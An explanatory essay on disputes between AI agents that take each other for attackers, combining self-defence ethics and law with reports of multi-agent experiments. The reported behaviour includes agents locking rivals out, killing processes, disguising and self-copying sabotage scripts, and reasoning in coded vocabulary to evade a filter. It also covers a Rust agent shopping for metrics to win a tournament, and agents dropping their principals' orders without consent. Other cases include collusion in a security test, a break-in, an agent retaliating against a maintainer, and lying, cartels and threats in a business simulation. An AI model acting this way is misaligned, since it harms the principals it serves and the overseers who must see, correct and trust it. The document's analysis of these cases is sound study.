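# Disputes between autonomous agents over self-defence, and whether they need a common arbiter

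## What is a dispute over defensive intervention?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents with different tasks or principals often share an environment, meaning a computer system, market or physical space where the actions of one affect the others. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, includes trading agents on market platforms and autonomous cyber-defence systems among the agents that have begun to interact. A defensive intervention occurs when one agent blocks, disables or restrains another because it believes the other is causing or threatening harm. A dispute over the intervention begins when the other side denies that there was anything to defend against.

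Suppose that two firms rent space on one server. Firm A runs a security agent there to keep intruders out. Firm B runs a software-building agent (the builder) with orders to update a code library that both firms' programs use. One night the builder starts to rewrite several hundred files. The security agent sees files changing in bulk, takes this for an attack and stops the builder's processes. The builder finds its processes stopped and its work half done, takes that for an attack, and uses its administrator rights to lock the security agent out of the server. In the morning, each agent reports to its firm that it was defending itself.

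This can happen even if neither agent is malicious or defective. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had incompatible tasks on one machine and quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Words such as "takes" and "believes" refer here to the assessment an agent acted on and imply nothing about machine minds.

### The conditions of justified defence

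Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers have long asked when one person may harm another in self-defence, and their answers supply a vocabulary for the server case. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) gives four conditions on which philosophers generally agree: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some reason to put the defender's interests before the target's, the force is proportionate to the threat, and the force is necessary to avert it. The legal doctrine discussed in *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) also requires that the attack be imminent, and it accepts a reasonable belief in an attack even if there was none. Firm A and firm B can disagree about each of the usual conditions, which are a real or reasonably believed threat, imminence, necessity and proportionality.

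Nobody will dispute that the files changed. Firm B will say that its builder was doing routine maintenance on a shared library, and firm A will answer that no one gave firm B permission to rewrite code on which firm A's services run. If firm B is right, the builder posed no *unjustified* threat, however alarming it looked. Firm B could also take a middle position, accepting that stopping the builder was a sensible precaution but still claiming compensation from firm A. This would rely on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Defense* (2021) draws between two ways of justifying harm. Someone who is liable to defensive harm has no right against it in the circumstances and no claim to compensation afterwards. Someone who is harmed as the lesser evil, to prevent something much worse, keeps that right and, on a widespread intuition, deserves compensation.

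Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that self-defence comes before the attack it responds to, so it rests on a prediction. He finds that almost none of the large literature on self-defence addresses how probable the attack must be. Between people, the required probability can stay vague. But if the security agent works by scoring suspicious behaviour, someone at firm A had to pick the score at which it strikes, and firm B can call that score reckless.

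The security agent acted while the files were being rewritten, but that may not make the threat imminent. If the altered files would do nothing until the services restarted at six in the morning, the agent had hours to ask somebody. The builder's act is harder to classify. Its processes were already dead when it locked the security agent out, so it was either preventing the next strike or retaliating for the last one, and it could have used the same command for both. Not everyone accepts the imminence condition. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* argues that the law should drop it, because if force really is the only way to stop an attack, making the defender wait takes away the only defence there is. On that view, the hours before the restart matter only because they leave time for milder means.

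The necessity condition concerns whether milder means were available. The security agent could have suspended the builder's processes so that they could resume later, made the files read-only, or messaged firm B. On the simplest account, a defender must choose the least harmful option that can avert the threat. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* shows that this account gives no weight to the victim's interest in surviving. Suppose that shooting an attacker works nine times in ten and disarming her works half the time. The simple account requires the victim to try disarming her, because that does less harm and can succeed, and would still require it if the odds of disarming her fell to one in ten. One repair that the article considers lets the defender seek the best chance of success that proportionality permits, but requires the least harmful option that offers at least that chance. Firm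 B would then have to show that suspending the processes would have protected firm A as well as killing them did.

Whether force was necessary also depends on whose knowledge sets the standard. The same article describes a defender who shoots an attacker, unaware that a hidden button beneath his desk would have raised a barrier between them. The shooting was unnecessary given all the facts, but necessary given the evidence he had. The article favours judging by the defender's evidence, because otherwise almost no killing in self-defence would count as necessary. Under that standard, the two firms would argue about what evidence was available. If the builder had posted a notice of the update in a log that the security agent could have read but did not, they could disagree about whether the notice was available evidence or was like the hidden button.

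A defender can also be responsible for having so few options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who destroys his own Taser and then has only a gun left, and a variant in which he leaves the Taser at home on a day when he expects an attack. Firm A may similarly have given its security agent only the power to kill processes, which would make killing the mildest action the agent could take when it had to decide. The philosopher Jonas Haeg would count such past choices against the defender only if the threatener is not to blame, and a builder doing its assigned job may well be blameless.

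Proportionality compares the harm done with the good achieved. Killing someone to avoid a slap fails the test even if nothing else would stop the slap. The test is much stricter for harm to bystanders than for harm to the person who poses the threat. Firm B lost a night's work when the builder was stopped. If stopping it also left the library half updated and brought down a third tenant's website, the harm to that tenant needs a far stronger justification. The harm from the lock-out is less visible. While it lasted, the security agent could not guard firm A's services against real intruders. The two firms are unlikely to agree on whether firm B's lost night outweighs that risk.

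### Justified, mistaken and pretended defence

A defence is justified when the conditions hold. It is mistaken when the defender sincerely but wrongly believes they hold. It is pretended when the defender claims an assessment it never made, or brought about the attack to have an excuse. Rules that accept a reasonable belief that the conditions hold treat some mistaken defences as justified, and much of the disagreement is about this.

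The standard case comes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she aims a shotgun at him. Whether the twin may kill her to save himself depends on whether she is liable to be killed. If liability requires blame, she is not liable, because all her evidence suggested that he was the murderer. If it requires only moral responsibility, she is liable, because she chose to use force on evidence that might mislead her, and it is fairer for the harm to fall on the person who took that risk. The builder's right to hit back when the security agent attacks it by honest mistake depends on the same unsettled question of moral theory.

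Critics reply that gambles are normally optional, whereas a parent who has every reason to think that the visitor will murder her child is plausibly required to act. A security agent is also under orders to act. Firm A did have a choice when it deployed the agent, which suggests that firm A took the gamble. The losses on a server are also mostly work and money, which two firms can split.

Under the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, a defendant in English criminal law may rely on a belief he genuinely held, even if it was mistaken and the mistake was unreasonable. The belief's reasonableness is relevant only to whether he really held it. A badly tuned security agent that flags every bulk update as an intrusion would pass this test but fail one that required a reasonable belief.

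A dispute can also arise when neither agent is the aggressor. A party who is liable to defensive harm typically may not fight back. But some philosophers hold that each person may give extra weight to his own life, a prerogative that can permit two innocent parties to defend themselves against each other. Judging each agent by its own evidence leads to a similar conclusion, since both may have responded sensibly to what they could see.

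In *R. v Keane & Anor* (2010), the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a car passenger who, after a quarrel at a petrol station, asked the driver "what are you going to do about it?" and then knocked him down with one punch. The passenger's counsel argued that even a man who deliberately provokes a blow may defend himself against it. The court rejected this because it would let a bully taunt his victim into giving him an excuse for violence. But it accepted that the person who began the trouble may defend himself if the response is so disproportionate that the roles reverse. Firm A may suspect a similar pretext, in which firm B wanted the security agent gone and had its own builder act suspiciously to provoke a strike. The exception could also help firm A. Even if its agent was wrong to strike, a permanent lock-out might be so disproportionate that the agent could defend itself.

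Telling a pretended defence from a mistaken one requires finding out how the agent reached its decision. Inspectability is the degree to which one agent can learn how another decides, from its program, its reasoning or its records. A jury has to infer a defendant's belief from his conduct and testimony. An agent may leave a log of its reasoning, which provides more evidence, but an agent that expects its log to be read may tailor it to its readers.

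### Four questions inside one dispute

When the firms compare their reports, they may find that they disagree about any of four things:

- What happened? Which files changed, in what order did the agents act, and what did each take the other to be doing?
- Which rule applies? It might be the server's terms of use, firm A's security policy, or a general standard such as genuine or reasonable belief.
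- How does the rule apply to this case? Both firms may accept that force must be proportionate and differ over whether killing the processes was.
- Who enforces the answer? Someone has to restore the security agent's access, or make firm A pay for the lost night, if the loser does nothing.

Agreement on one of these can leave the others unresolved. Camera footage from the petrol station showed the driver turning back, with one hand in his pocket and the other moving, at about the moment the punch landed. Whether the movement was aggressive was still a matter of judgement.

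An arbiter is any third party that the two sides' dispute goes to, and it may answer one of the questions without answering the others. In English courts, the trial judge states the law, while the jury finds the facts and decides whether the response was reasonable. In the petrol-station case, the Court of Appeal declined to reassess the footage and considered only whether the trial judge had directed the jury correctly. Similarly, when Anthropic set 45 agents to search open-source programs for vulnerabilities, a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid, which is a question of fact. The company that hosts the server could release its logs without giving an opinion on blame. It could also enforce an outcome, by restoring both agents' access, without deciding who was right.

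English law is firmest in not letting the defender decide how a rule applies. The jury may have to judge him on the facts as he believed them to be, but whether his response was reasonable "is a test solely for the jury and not for him". This is close to the philosophers' case for a common judge. The jury must usually allow for the fact that a person in a confrontation has no time for debate. It is unclear how much of that allowance a program should get, because it may read a log in milliseconds but may also face an opponent that acts just as fast.

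Arbiters also differ in power. An arbitrator makes a ruling that someone will enforce even if the losing side objects, while a mediator hears both sides and can only recommend a solution. The hosting company is an arbitrator if it can cut off a tenant that ignores its decision. If it can only propose that the builder finish its update under supervision and that the security agent get its access back, either firm may decline, and the company is a mediator. Mediation can still be enough when the firms disagree only about what happened.

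### Whose dispute is it?

On one view, the agents stand in for their principals. The parties are firm A and firm B, and the agents' logs are evidence, like the camera footage. It is then imprecise to say that either agent was "defending itself", because the security agent protected firm A's services and the builder protected firm B's work. The British government's *Self defence at place of residence circular* lists defence of another and defence of property alongside self-defence, so the law already has categories for this. The principals also decide whether to complain, settle or let the matter drop. Several theorists surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that nobody may defend another person who validly refuses the help. Firm B might well have preferred losing a night's work to a feud with its neighbour, and if it had told the builder so, the lock-out would have been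 unjustified.

The other view treats the agents as parties. They made the assessments, and they hold private information, meaning facts about themselves that the other side cannot observe. They can state their case within seconds, while the damage may go on for hours before anyone at either firm wakes up. Being a party may mean only that an agent can file a complaint, answer one, and receive an order. A stronger version of this view gives agents claims of their own. The definition Schroeder de Witt uses allows both views, because it covers agents that pursue their own objectives and agents that pursue objectives delegated by principals, who may themselves be artificial. The builder, for example, might take orders only from a planning agent, which takes its orders from a person at firm B.

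Whether a ruling is directed at firm B or the builder affects what it can do. An order against firm B affects the builder only when somebody at the firm changes the builder's instructions. An order to the builder could take effect at once, but the builder has no money to pay for the damage.

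## What do AI agents do when they take each other for attackers?

The security agent and the builder are invented, but in August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described real agents with incompatible tasks that got into much the same quarrel. Their behaviour is the most direct evidence so far of what agents do when each takes the others for saboteurs.

### Three agents and one backend

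The experiment used three agents, all copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held an application's backend (the part that runs on a server), which was written in the programming language Python. One agent had orders to move the backend to Go, another to Rust and the third to TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Their logged reasoning shows that they had administrator rights and could use them to cut off one another's access.

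The researchers let the agents work for four hours at a time, did 120 runs with each model, and sorted the runs by how they ended:

- In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out, for example by disabling their accounts or taking away their administrator rights.
- In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up and refused to take any further part.
- In a truce, all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other means.
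- The remaining runs never reached a settlement.

Fights broke out with every model, but how they ended depended on the model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were settled within two hours.

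The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed the lock-out and joined a truce. The researchers say that models of this class often succeeded in locking others out before they tried anything more constructive, and they conclude that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative. If firm B's builder had locked out the security agent at midnight and restored its access at two, with an apology, the night would count as a truce by this measure, even though firm A's services were unguarded for two hours.

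### From interference to sabotage

An agent that suspects an attack has usually noticed a real change. Suppose the Go agent installs its version of the backend and later finds the Rust version running in its place. The cause could be a software fault, a colleague with other orders, or a saboteur. The agents in the experiment quickly assumed sabotage. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, says two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. The Go agent knows its own orders are genuine but has no sign that somebody gave the Rust agent equally genuine ones, so whoever removed its work looks like an intruder.

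Next, the agent protects its work. Agents wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for competing processes and killed them. An agent may intend such a script as a defence, but if the application can run on only one backend, protecting one version means destroying the others. The Rust agent, whose program is killed every time it starts, has much better evidence of hostility than the Go agent had at first. The scripts also keep running whether or not any agent reconsiders them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that human developers would send a message and take days to sort the matter out, whereas a conflict at machine speed has no cooling-off period. Most of the people TechRadar asked work for security companies and have a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but Anthropic also observes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

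The agents then began to disguise what they were doing. An Opus 4.6 agent working on the Rust version planned to label its program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's guard would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave a harmless-sounding name to a script that killed its rivals' processes. Others planted malicious code that looked like a rival's work. Some of the sabotage programs also copied themselves. An agent that discovers a disguised program has good reason to suspect bad faith. Each agent was wrong when it first treated the others as attackers, but its response helped turn them into attackers.

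This makes it harder to name the aggressor later, because the answer depends on whether the dispute started with the first harm or the first deliberate attack. Whoever reads the logs will find that the first harm came from an ordinary installation by an agent that meant no harm, and that the agent that first attacked deliberately sincerely believed it was defending itself.

A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other two agents' administrator rights. In its reasoning, it called this very aggressive and "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the production system unusable. This lesser-evil argument fails the necessity condition if milder means were available, and the agent left out of its comparison the option of leaving the others a note or asking whoever had given the orders. It considered using force even though it had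 guessed that its opponents might be colleagues, and therefore innocent.

In the runs that ended well, agents concluded that the others were following conflicting instructions. They apologised in text files or in comments on code changes, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly by running a hidden program. So Krell's complaint that the agents never reported their malicious actions to their operators cannot be true of every run.

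Anthropic suspects that two abilities separate the agents that stood down from those that kept fighting. The first is considering what other agents want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this as they escalated, citing their orders as justification. The second is the judgement to stop and defer to a person when instructions are ambiguous. People use autonomous agents largely because they get past obstacles without asking, and an agent does the same thing when it treats another agent as an obstacle. The explanation fits the transcripts, but it remains a conjecture because the experiment did not vary either ability separately.

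### Does a truce settle the dispute?

A truce stops the sabotage, but somebody still has to decide which language the backend will use, because even agents that understand each other perfectly cannot all carry out their orders. The agents that stood down and called for a human ended the fight themselves but left the dispute to a third party. Anthropic counts both these agents and any that settled everything among themselves as reaching a truce, so the 98% figure does not mean that Mythos 5 agents could do without an arbiter.

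In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the whole question without human involvement. They held a tournament to compare how the application performed in each language, and the losers gave way to the winner. In its reasoning during one such run, the Rust agent proposed that all parties agree on an objective and verifiable criterion, noted that Rust would probably win, and described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would still favour Rust, and warned itself against being seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

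Anyone can repeat a test of this kind and check the winner, but the choice of test was not objective, and it largely decided the result. A company may want TypeScript because its staff already write it, or Go because it finds Go programs easier to maintain, and a performance test measures neither staff experience nor ease of maintenance. The Rust agent may not have deceived anybody, since the losers were copies of the same model and presumably knew as well as it did that Rust programs tend to be fast. They may have accepted a contest they expected to lose because it offered an orderly way to end the fight.

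Whether the tournament served the principals depends on what they had authorised. If all three orders came from careless managers in one company, the company mainly needs a backend that works, and the tournament gave it one. But if each agent worked for a different client, two of the clients lost what they asked for through a procedure they didn't know about. A lawyer who thinks a claim is hopeless still needs the client's consent to drop it. One losing agent was told to deliver a Go backend and the other a TypeScript backend, and nothing in the task authorised them to bargain away those instructions.

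The concession also binds only the agents that made it. The client who wanted Go can repeat the order the next morning, perhaps to a new agent that knows nothing of the tournament, and restart the conflict. For the principals, the tournament's result is a proposal with some evidence behind it. They might well approve it, since the alternative was four hours of sabotage and possibly no working backend, but the agents conceded before anyone could ask the principals.

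### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic based this test on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran it on its own models. The 120 runs per model repeat a single situation, so they show how reliably Mythos 5 makes peace over this backend but are little evidence of how often it would do so in a dispute over money, data or a half-finished security update.

Each agent also faced two copies of itself. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so an agent inclined to stand down probably had opponents inclined to do the same. Mythos 5 could not count on that against Sonnet 4.6 or another developer's agent. If it removed its defences while the other side kept fighting, it might be locked out.

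The goals were also incompatible, since no division of the backend could satisfy all three orders. Many real disputes should be easier to settle, including the one between firm A and firm B, where a supervised update could satisfy both. But the experiment was easier than real life in another way, because none of the three agents set out to do harm. A shared server also attracts real intruders, who could easily exploit an agent that always assumes an innocent conflict of instructions. Krell makes the related point that an attacker need not break into an agent. It may be enough to arrange the shared environment so that the agent sees hostility and does the damage itself.

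The agents in the experiment had no arbiter with the power to decide their dispute, so the results cannot show whether a ruling would have come sooner than the truces or served the users better than the tournaments. The experiment also had no condition in which the agents knew about each other from the start. Adding one would help to show how much of the fighting came from the conflicting orders and how much from the agents' ignorance of each other, which a notice on the shared machine might have prevented.

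Mythos 5 may also have behaved differently because it suspected that it was being tested. Anthropic says in the model's system card, a report on safety tests and other findings that accompanies a release, that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider this possibility. Three agents with contradictory orders and full administrator rights might well look like a test. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to reduce this awareness in other tests, its behaviour did not change dramatically. This makes it less likely that such awareness affected the result of this experiment, but does not rule it out.

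### Finding out who is right, and acting on it

Making peace is easier when the parties can establish what happened and put it right. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, measures how well agents do both. Each of its 600 tasks places one agent in a simulated workplace with files, logs, images of monitoring screens and messages from other agents, some of them outdated or false. For example, a sub-agent, relying on old data, reports that a new software release works and urges the team to send customers to it, but the monitoring screens show the release failing. The agent under test has to find out which account is true, reverse the release and complete any handover to the other agents.

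Each task in the benchmark has a correct answer that was fixed before the evidence was generated, and a reference solution confirmed that the task was solvable. An agent passes only if it meets every required check. The best of the 15 models in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 28.7% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 25.2%. In a side experiment, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 30.7% when it could take up to 60 steps per task instead of 20. GPT-6 Astra met about two thirds of the individual checks, so the low pass rates partly reflect the strict standard.

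Weaker models tended to accept what other agents told them, while stronger ones looked at the screens and cited the evidence. But agents that worked out who was right did not always fix the problem. In one set of scenarios, the models passed 28.1% of the tasks that asked them only to investigate a conflict, and 11.0% of those that also asked them to resolve it, for instance by reversing a change or revoking a permission. In a comparison set that never required such action, tasks at the corresponding positions in the sequence had similar pass rates. Lai and colleagues estimate that having to act lowered the pass rate by 18.2 percentage points.

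That estimate is uncertain. It is based on 20 underlying scenarios, its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.2 to 29.1 points, and an exact test gives a p-value of .052, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. A task that requires a repair as well as a diagnosis also gives the models more chances to fail, and one failed check fails the whole task. The average share of checks the models passed fell by only 7.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

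There is stronger evidence that agents leave work unfinished. Every model failed at least 58% of the closing actions, such as releasing a lock on a shared file or handing a task back to another agent. GPT-6 Astra rarely ran out of steps and often stopped before it had finished cleaning up. This matters for truces, because a truce after a lock-out achieves little until somebody restores the other side's access and removes the scripts that kill its processes. An agent may sincerely agree to stand down and still leave one of those scripts running, which the other side could take for treachery.

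CLASHarness tests conflicting reports, permissions and locks, but not self-defence. The other agents exist only as logs and messages, so they cannot strike back, answer a question or accept an apology. The instructions also tell the agent that the claims conflict, whereas the agents in Anthropic's experiment had to discover that anyone else was there. Of the four questions in a dispute, the benchmark mainly covers what happened and whether an agent can carry out the answer. A model could score well on it and still overreact when another agent kills its processes.

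### Cases outside the laboratory

One unplanned fight between agents has been made public. Anthropic monitors most of its models' internal traffic, including test runs, and the system card for Mythos 5 describes a single case of what it calls a multi-agent turf war. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a flaw in the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a request limit. Many killed the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They disguised process names, launched decoys and wrote background scripts to kill duplicates.

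These agents' orders did not conflict. One agent's solution took nothing from another's except some of the shared resources, so agents can fight without the incompatible goals that Anthropic built into its experiment. The accident also involved the model that later made peace in 98% of its runs, although the agents may have been earlier versions of it.

Some of the agents were wrong even about who was attacking them. They assumed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words and killing their processes, so they began to reason in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This made it harder for anyone to learn afterwards why they had acted. Agents that blame a filter will not look for a neighbour to negotiate with. These agents needed information from someone who could see the whole machine. They all worked for one company, so there was no dispute between principals,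 and the company could end the matter by repairing the launcher.

In no publicly documented case up to October 2026 has one principal's agent acted in defence against another principal's agent and the two sides then disputed who was the aggressor. Security software stops hostile programs every day, but the owners of those programs do not come forward to argue that they were harmless. Older automated programs, including Wikipedia's editing bots, have also clashed, but neither side was defending itself against a supposed attack.

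In the best-known recent incidents, AI agents colluded rather than treating each other as attackers. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, and the Mythos 5 agents that coordinated across separate test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. In both cases, the testers meant the agents to work independently. Anderson finds no evidence so far that any of the OpenAI agents tried to report or stop the rest. If one had blocked the others to protect Hugging Face, that would have been a clear real-world case of defensive intervention. He tentatively explains their inaction by suggesting that agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and such agents had little reason to object.

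Other incidents involved only one agent. Anthropic found that a single instance carried out each of the break-ins that Claude models committed during their own security tests. In a study of agents' misbehaviour in simulations, Anthropic (2026) cites the earlier case of an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. After a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected its contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was retaliation over a blocked task, but against a human rather than another agent.

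The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such disputes do not happen. Anthropic found its turf war because its automated tools were reading its agents' records. Krell says most corporate security teams do not yet collect data on how agents interact, and a company without such data might see only a job that kept failing.

Developers may also make such fights more likely by training agents to resist hostile peers. Anderson reports that after Anthropic introduced training of this kind, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses run by agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left this training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson warns that agents trained to resist their peers may hold on to their own goals more stubbornly and escalate avoidable conflicts. However, agents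 that defer too readily to their peers can join a collective attack, as OpenAI's did.

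## May an agent be the judge in its own case?

Each agent in the backend experiment decided for itself that it was under attack and how to respond. This is self-help, which means enforcing one's own claim without asking a third party. Political philosophers have asked for centuries whether people may settle disputes this way in a "state of nature", where there is no government. Some of the objections concern human weaknesses that a machine might not have.

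### Fear, bias and passion

Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that competition, distrust (which he calls "diffidence") and glory lead people to fight for gain, safety and reputation respectively. Distrust fits the server case best, because neither agent profits from ruining the other and each strikes to protect itself. Hobbes concludes that people without a common power to keep them in awe are at war, and he counts a standing readiness to fight as war. He grants that nobody would need a government if large numbers of people would observe justice without such a power, but he does not expect this to happen.

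The backend experiment supports Hobbes only in part, because the Mythos 5 agents nearly always made peace without an authority above them. A common power is therefore not the only way to end a fight, at least among copies of one model. Hobbes could reply that this peace lasts only until a client repeats the original order.

Hobbes also holds that without a common power there is no law, and that without law nothing is unjust. If that were true of the server at night, firm A and firm B could not sensibly ask which agent was in the wrong.

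John Locke, in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), disagrees. He thinks that a law of nature binds everyone even without a government and forbids them to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. That law would be useless if nobody enforced it, so everyone may punish offenders, in proportion to the offence and as far as reparation and restraint require. On this view, an agent may be the judge in its own case. But Locke thinks people have good reason to give up this power, because the state of nature lacks three things:

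- A settled, known law. People could work out the law of nature by reason, but self-interest and ignorance keep them from accepting it in their own cases.
- An impartial judge with authority. Passion and revenge carry people too far in their own cases, and indifference makes them careless in other people's.
- Power to carry out the sentence. Offenders who can resist by force usually do, which makes punishing them dangerous.

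An agent may be partial even without passion. The Rust agent that proposed a performance contest calmly looked for measures that would favour Rust. But Locke's case for a common judge depends on how badly the parties judge. He says that people would not need to form separate political societies but for the "corruption and viciousness of degenerate men". Developers could therefore weaken his case by training agents to be more impartial, and each improvement would weaken it further.

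Locke also distinguishes defence from punishment. People who enter a political society let its laws regulate their power to protect themselves, but they entirely give up their power to punish. The law might allow the builder's lock-out, within limits, if it prevented another strike, but if it was retaliation, firm B should not have let its agent do it.

Locke also warns that a common judge may be no better than letting each party judge its own case. An absolute monarch judges his own case too, and his subjects must submit to him, whereas nobody in the state of nature has to submit to a neighbour. A hosting company that ruled on a dispute caused by its own faulty software would be in the monarch's position.

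### Why good intentions are not enough

Immanuel Kant argues in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that people need public institutions "no matter how good and right-loving" they are. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Arthur Ripstein (2009) reconstructs the argument around three separate defects: unilateral choice, lack of assurance and indeterminacy. All three would remain even if everybody were fair and well informed.

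Unilateral choice is a problem because anyone who acquires property puts everyone else under a new duty to leave it alone, even when the owner is not using it. No private person has the authority to impose duties on others just by deciding to. The philosopher John Simmons objects that people do this all the time, such as when they occupy a public tennis court or register a patent. Ripstein answers that public courts and patent offices exist only where there are public institutions, so these examples already presuppose public authority to impose such duties. Suppose the builder reserves the shared library for the night. The security agent has a reason to respect the reservation if the builder uses a file lock that the server's rules recognise, but it may question the builder's right to the library if the builder only leaves a note claiming it.

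Lack of assurance would be a problem even if everyone agreed about who owned what. Someone who leaves other people's goods alone, with no assurance that they will leave hers alone, lets them use her restraint for their own purposes. Kant thinks that nobody has a duty to accept this, so nobody in the state of nature has an enforceable right to things they do not physically hold. His argument resembles the worry that whoever keeps a bargain first will be cheated, but it applies even if the other side happens to be honest, because he thinks that nobody should have to rely on this. The remedy is public enforcement, which guarantees that owners can recover what they lose and makes taking their goods pointless.

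Indeterminacy arises because a general rule cannot settle which cases fall under it. If applying a rule always took another rule, the chain of rules would never end, so at some point somebody has to judge. Two neighbours may sincerely disagree about where their boundary lies, and neither has a duty to accept the other's judgement. A court can settle the matter, even though it may be wrong, because it has public authority to decide for both. Firm A and firm B could likewise have the same logs, the same terms of use and no ill will, and still disagree about whether rewriting a shared library in bulk is an attack. The security agent might read the builder's program and be sure of what the builder will do, but it would still have to judge whether that is an attack.

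Kant's remedy for the three defects is a legislature to authorise claims, an executive to enforce them and a judiciary to apply the law in disputed cases. He thinks each needs the other two. If nobody enforced a court's rulings, for example, those who obeyed them would be at the mercy of those who didn't.

The arguments about unilateral choice and assurance cover only acquired rights, such as property and contract. Kant thinks that, with or without a state, people may defend their own bodies and whatever they are holding, because nobody can take a held object without touching or moving the holder. This exception doesn't apply on the server, because deleting firm A's files touches nobody. The two agents are fighting only over property and contract, so both arguments apply in full. This would change only if an agent had a claim of its own to go on running, comparable to a person's right to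 her body.

But firm A and firm B live under a state and can sue each other, so they are not in a state of nature. Taken strictly, the argument requires a court for the principals, which they already have. It does not show that the agents need another court that can rule during the dispute. Ripstein accepts that a court's later verdict does not always guide someone who must decide on the spot whether to use force. The verdict can still make the parties' claims consistent afterwards, when one may have to compensate the other. Kant's argument applies more directly to agents whose principals answer to no common court or cannot be identified.

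A private agreement is a poor substitute for a common arbiter. Kant accepts that people may recognise one another's claims and set up their own procedures for disputes, but he denies that these procedures have authority, because any member may withdraw when its aims change. Locke similarly says that not every compact ends the state of nature. By this standard, the hosting company's terms of use bind firm A and firm B only because a state enforces contracts.

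A firm that mainly wants its website back may find this standard too demanding. If the agents on a server settle nearly all their disputes peacefully, the firm has little reason to care that Kant would call their agreement a coincidence. Kant accepts that yielding can be prudent, especially when little is at stake. He leaves agents free to settle by themselves, but denies that a settlement binds anyone who did not agree to it.

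### Could a common judge arise by itself?

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from Locke's state of nature and asks what people there would do about their disputes. They could ask a neutral party to judge, and they could hire firms to protect them. But two protection agencies may disagree about who is right, and one may try to punish the client whom the other is protecting. Nozick considers three outcomes:

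- One agency always wins, and the loser's clients move to the winner.
- Each wins near its own centre of power, so customers move or switch until each territory has one agency.
- They are evenly matched, and to avoid endless costly battles they agree to obey a third judge whenever they disagree.

In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces rights, although nobody set out to create it. Nozick calls this kind of account an invisible-hand explanation. The market for protection tends towards monopoly because the value of an agency's protection depends on how strong its rivals are. Hardly anyone wants to stay with the second-strongest agency if the strongest can beat it.

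Firms that sell security agents could develop as Nozick's protective agencies do. If firm A's agent beats every other agent on the server, the other tenants have a reason to buy it too. If two products keep disabling each other, their makers have a reason to agree on a referee. However, Nozick assumes that the agencies act in good faith. He doubts that a boycott would restrain an "outlaw" agency, because expecting it to work requires optimistic assumptions about how little the agency can keep secret.

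This story explains how a common judge might arise, but not why that judge is entitled to stop people who would rather judge for themselves. Eric Mack, in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, reports that Nozick discussed the question at length with the economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist who rejected even a minimal state. If an independent enforcer punishes only people who really have violated his rights, a dominant agency has no obvious right to interfere. A reviewer for the magazine *Reason* therefore considers the crucial cases to be those where the enforcer's action *risks* violating someone's rights. How he determines guilt matters because he may punish the innocent.

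Nozick argues that people may resist a procedure of judgement if it is unreliable or unfair, or if nobody has shown them that it is reliable. He includes the second case because a person facing punishment cannot tell a good secret procedure from a bad one. The enforcer must also know that the procedure is reliable. If he punishes people on the toss of a coin, he acts wrongly even when they turn out to be guilty.

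Firm A may claim that its security agent correctly classifies 99% of harmless updates and 99% of intrusions. If only one bulk rewrite in a hundred is an intrusion, then among 10,000 rewrites the agent will stop 99 of the 100 intrusions and 99 of the 9,900 harmless updates, so half of the rewrites it stops will be harmless. Firm B needs to know both the error rates and how common intrusions are before it can accept the agent's verdict. If firm A keeps these figures secret, then on Nozick's view firm B may resist even if the agent is reliable.

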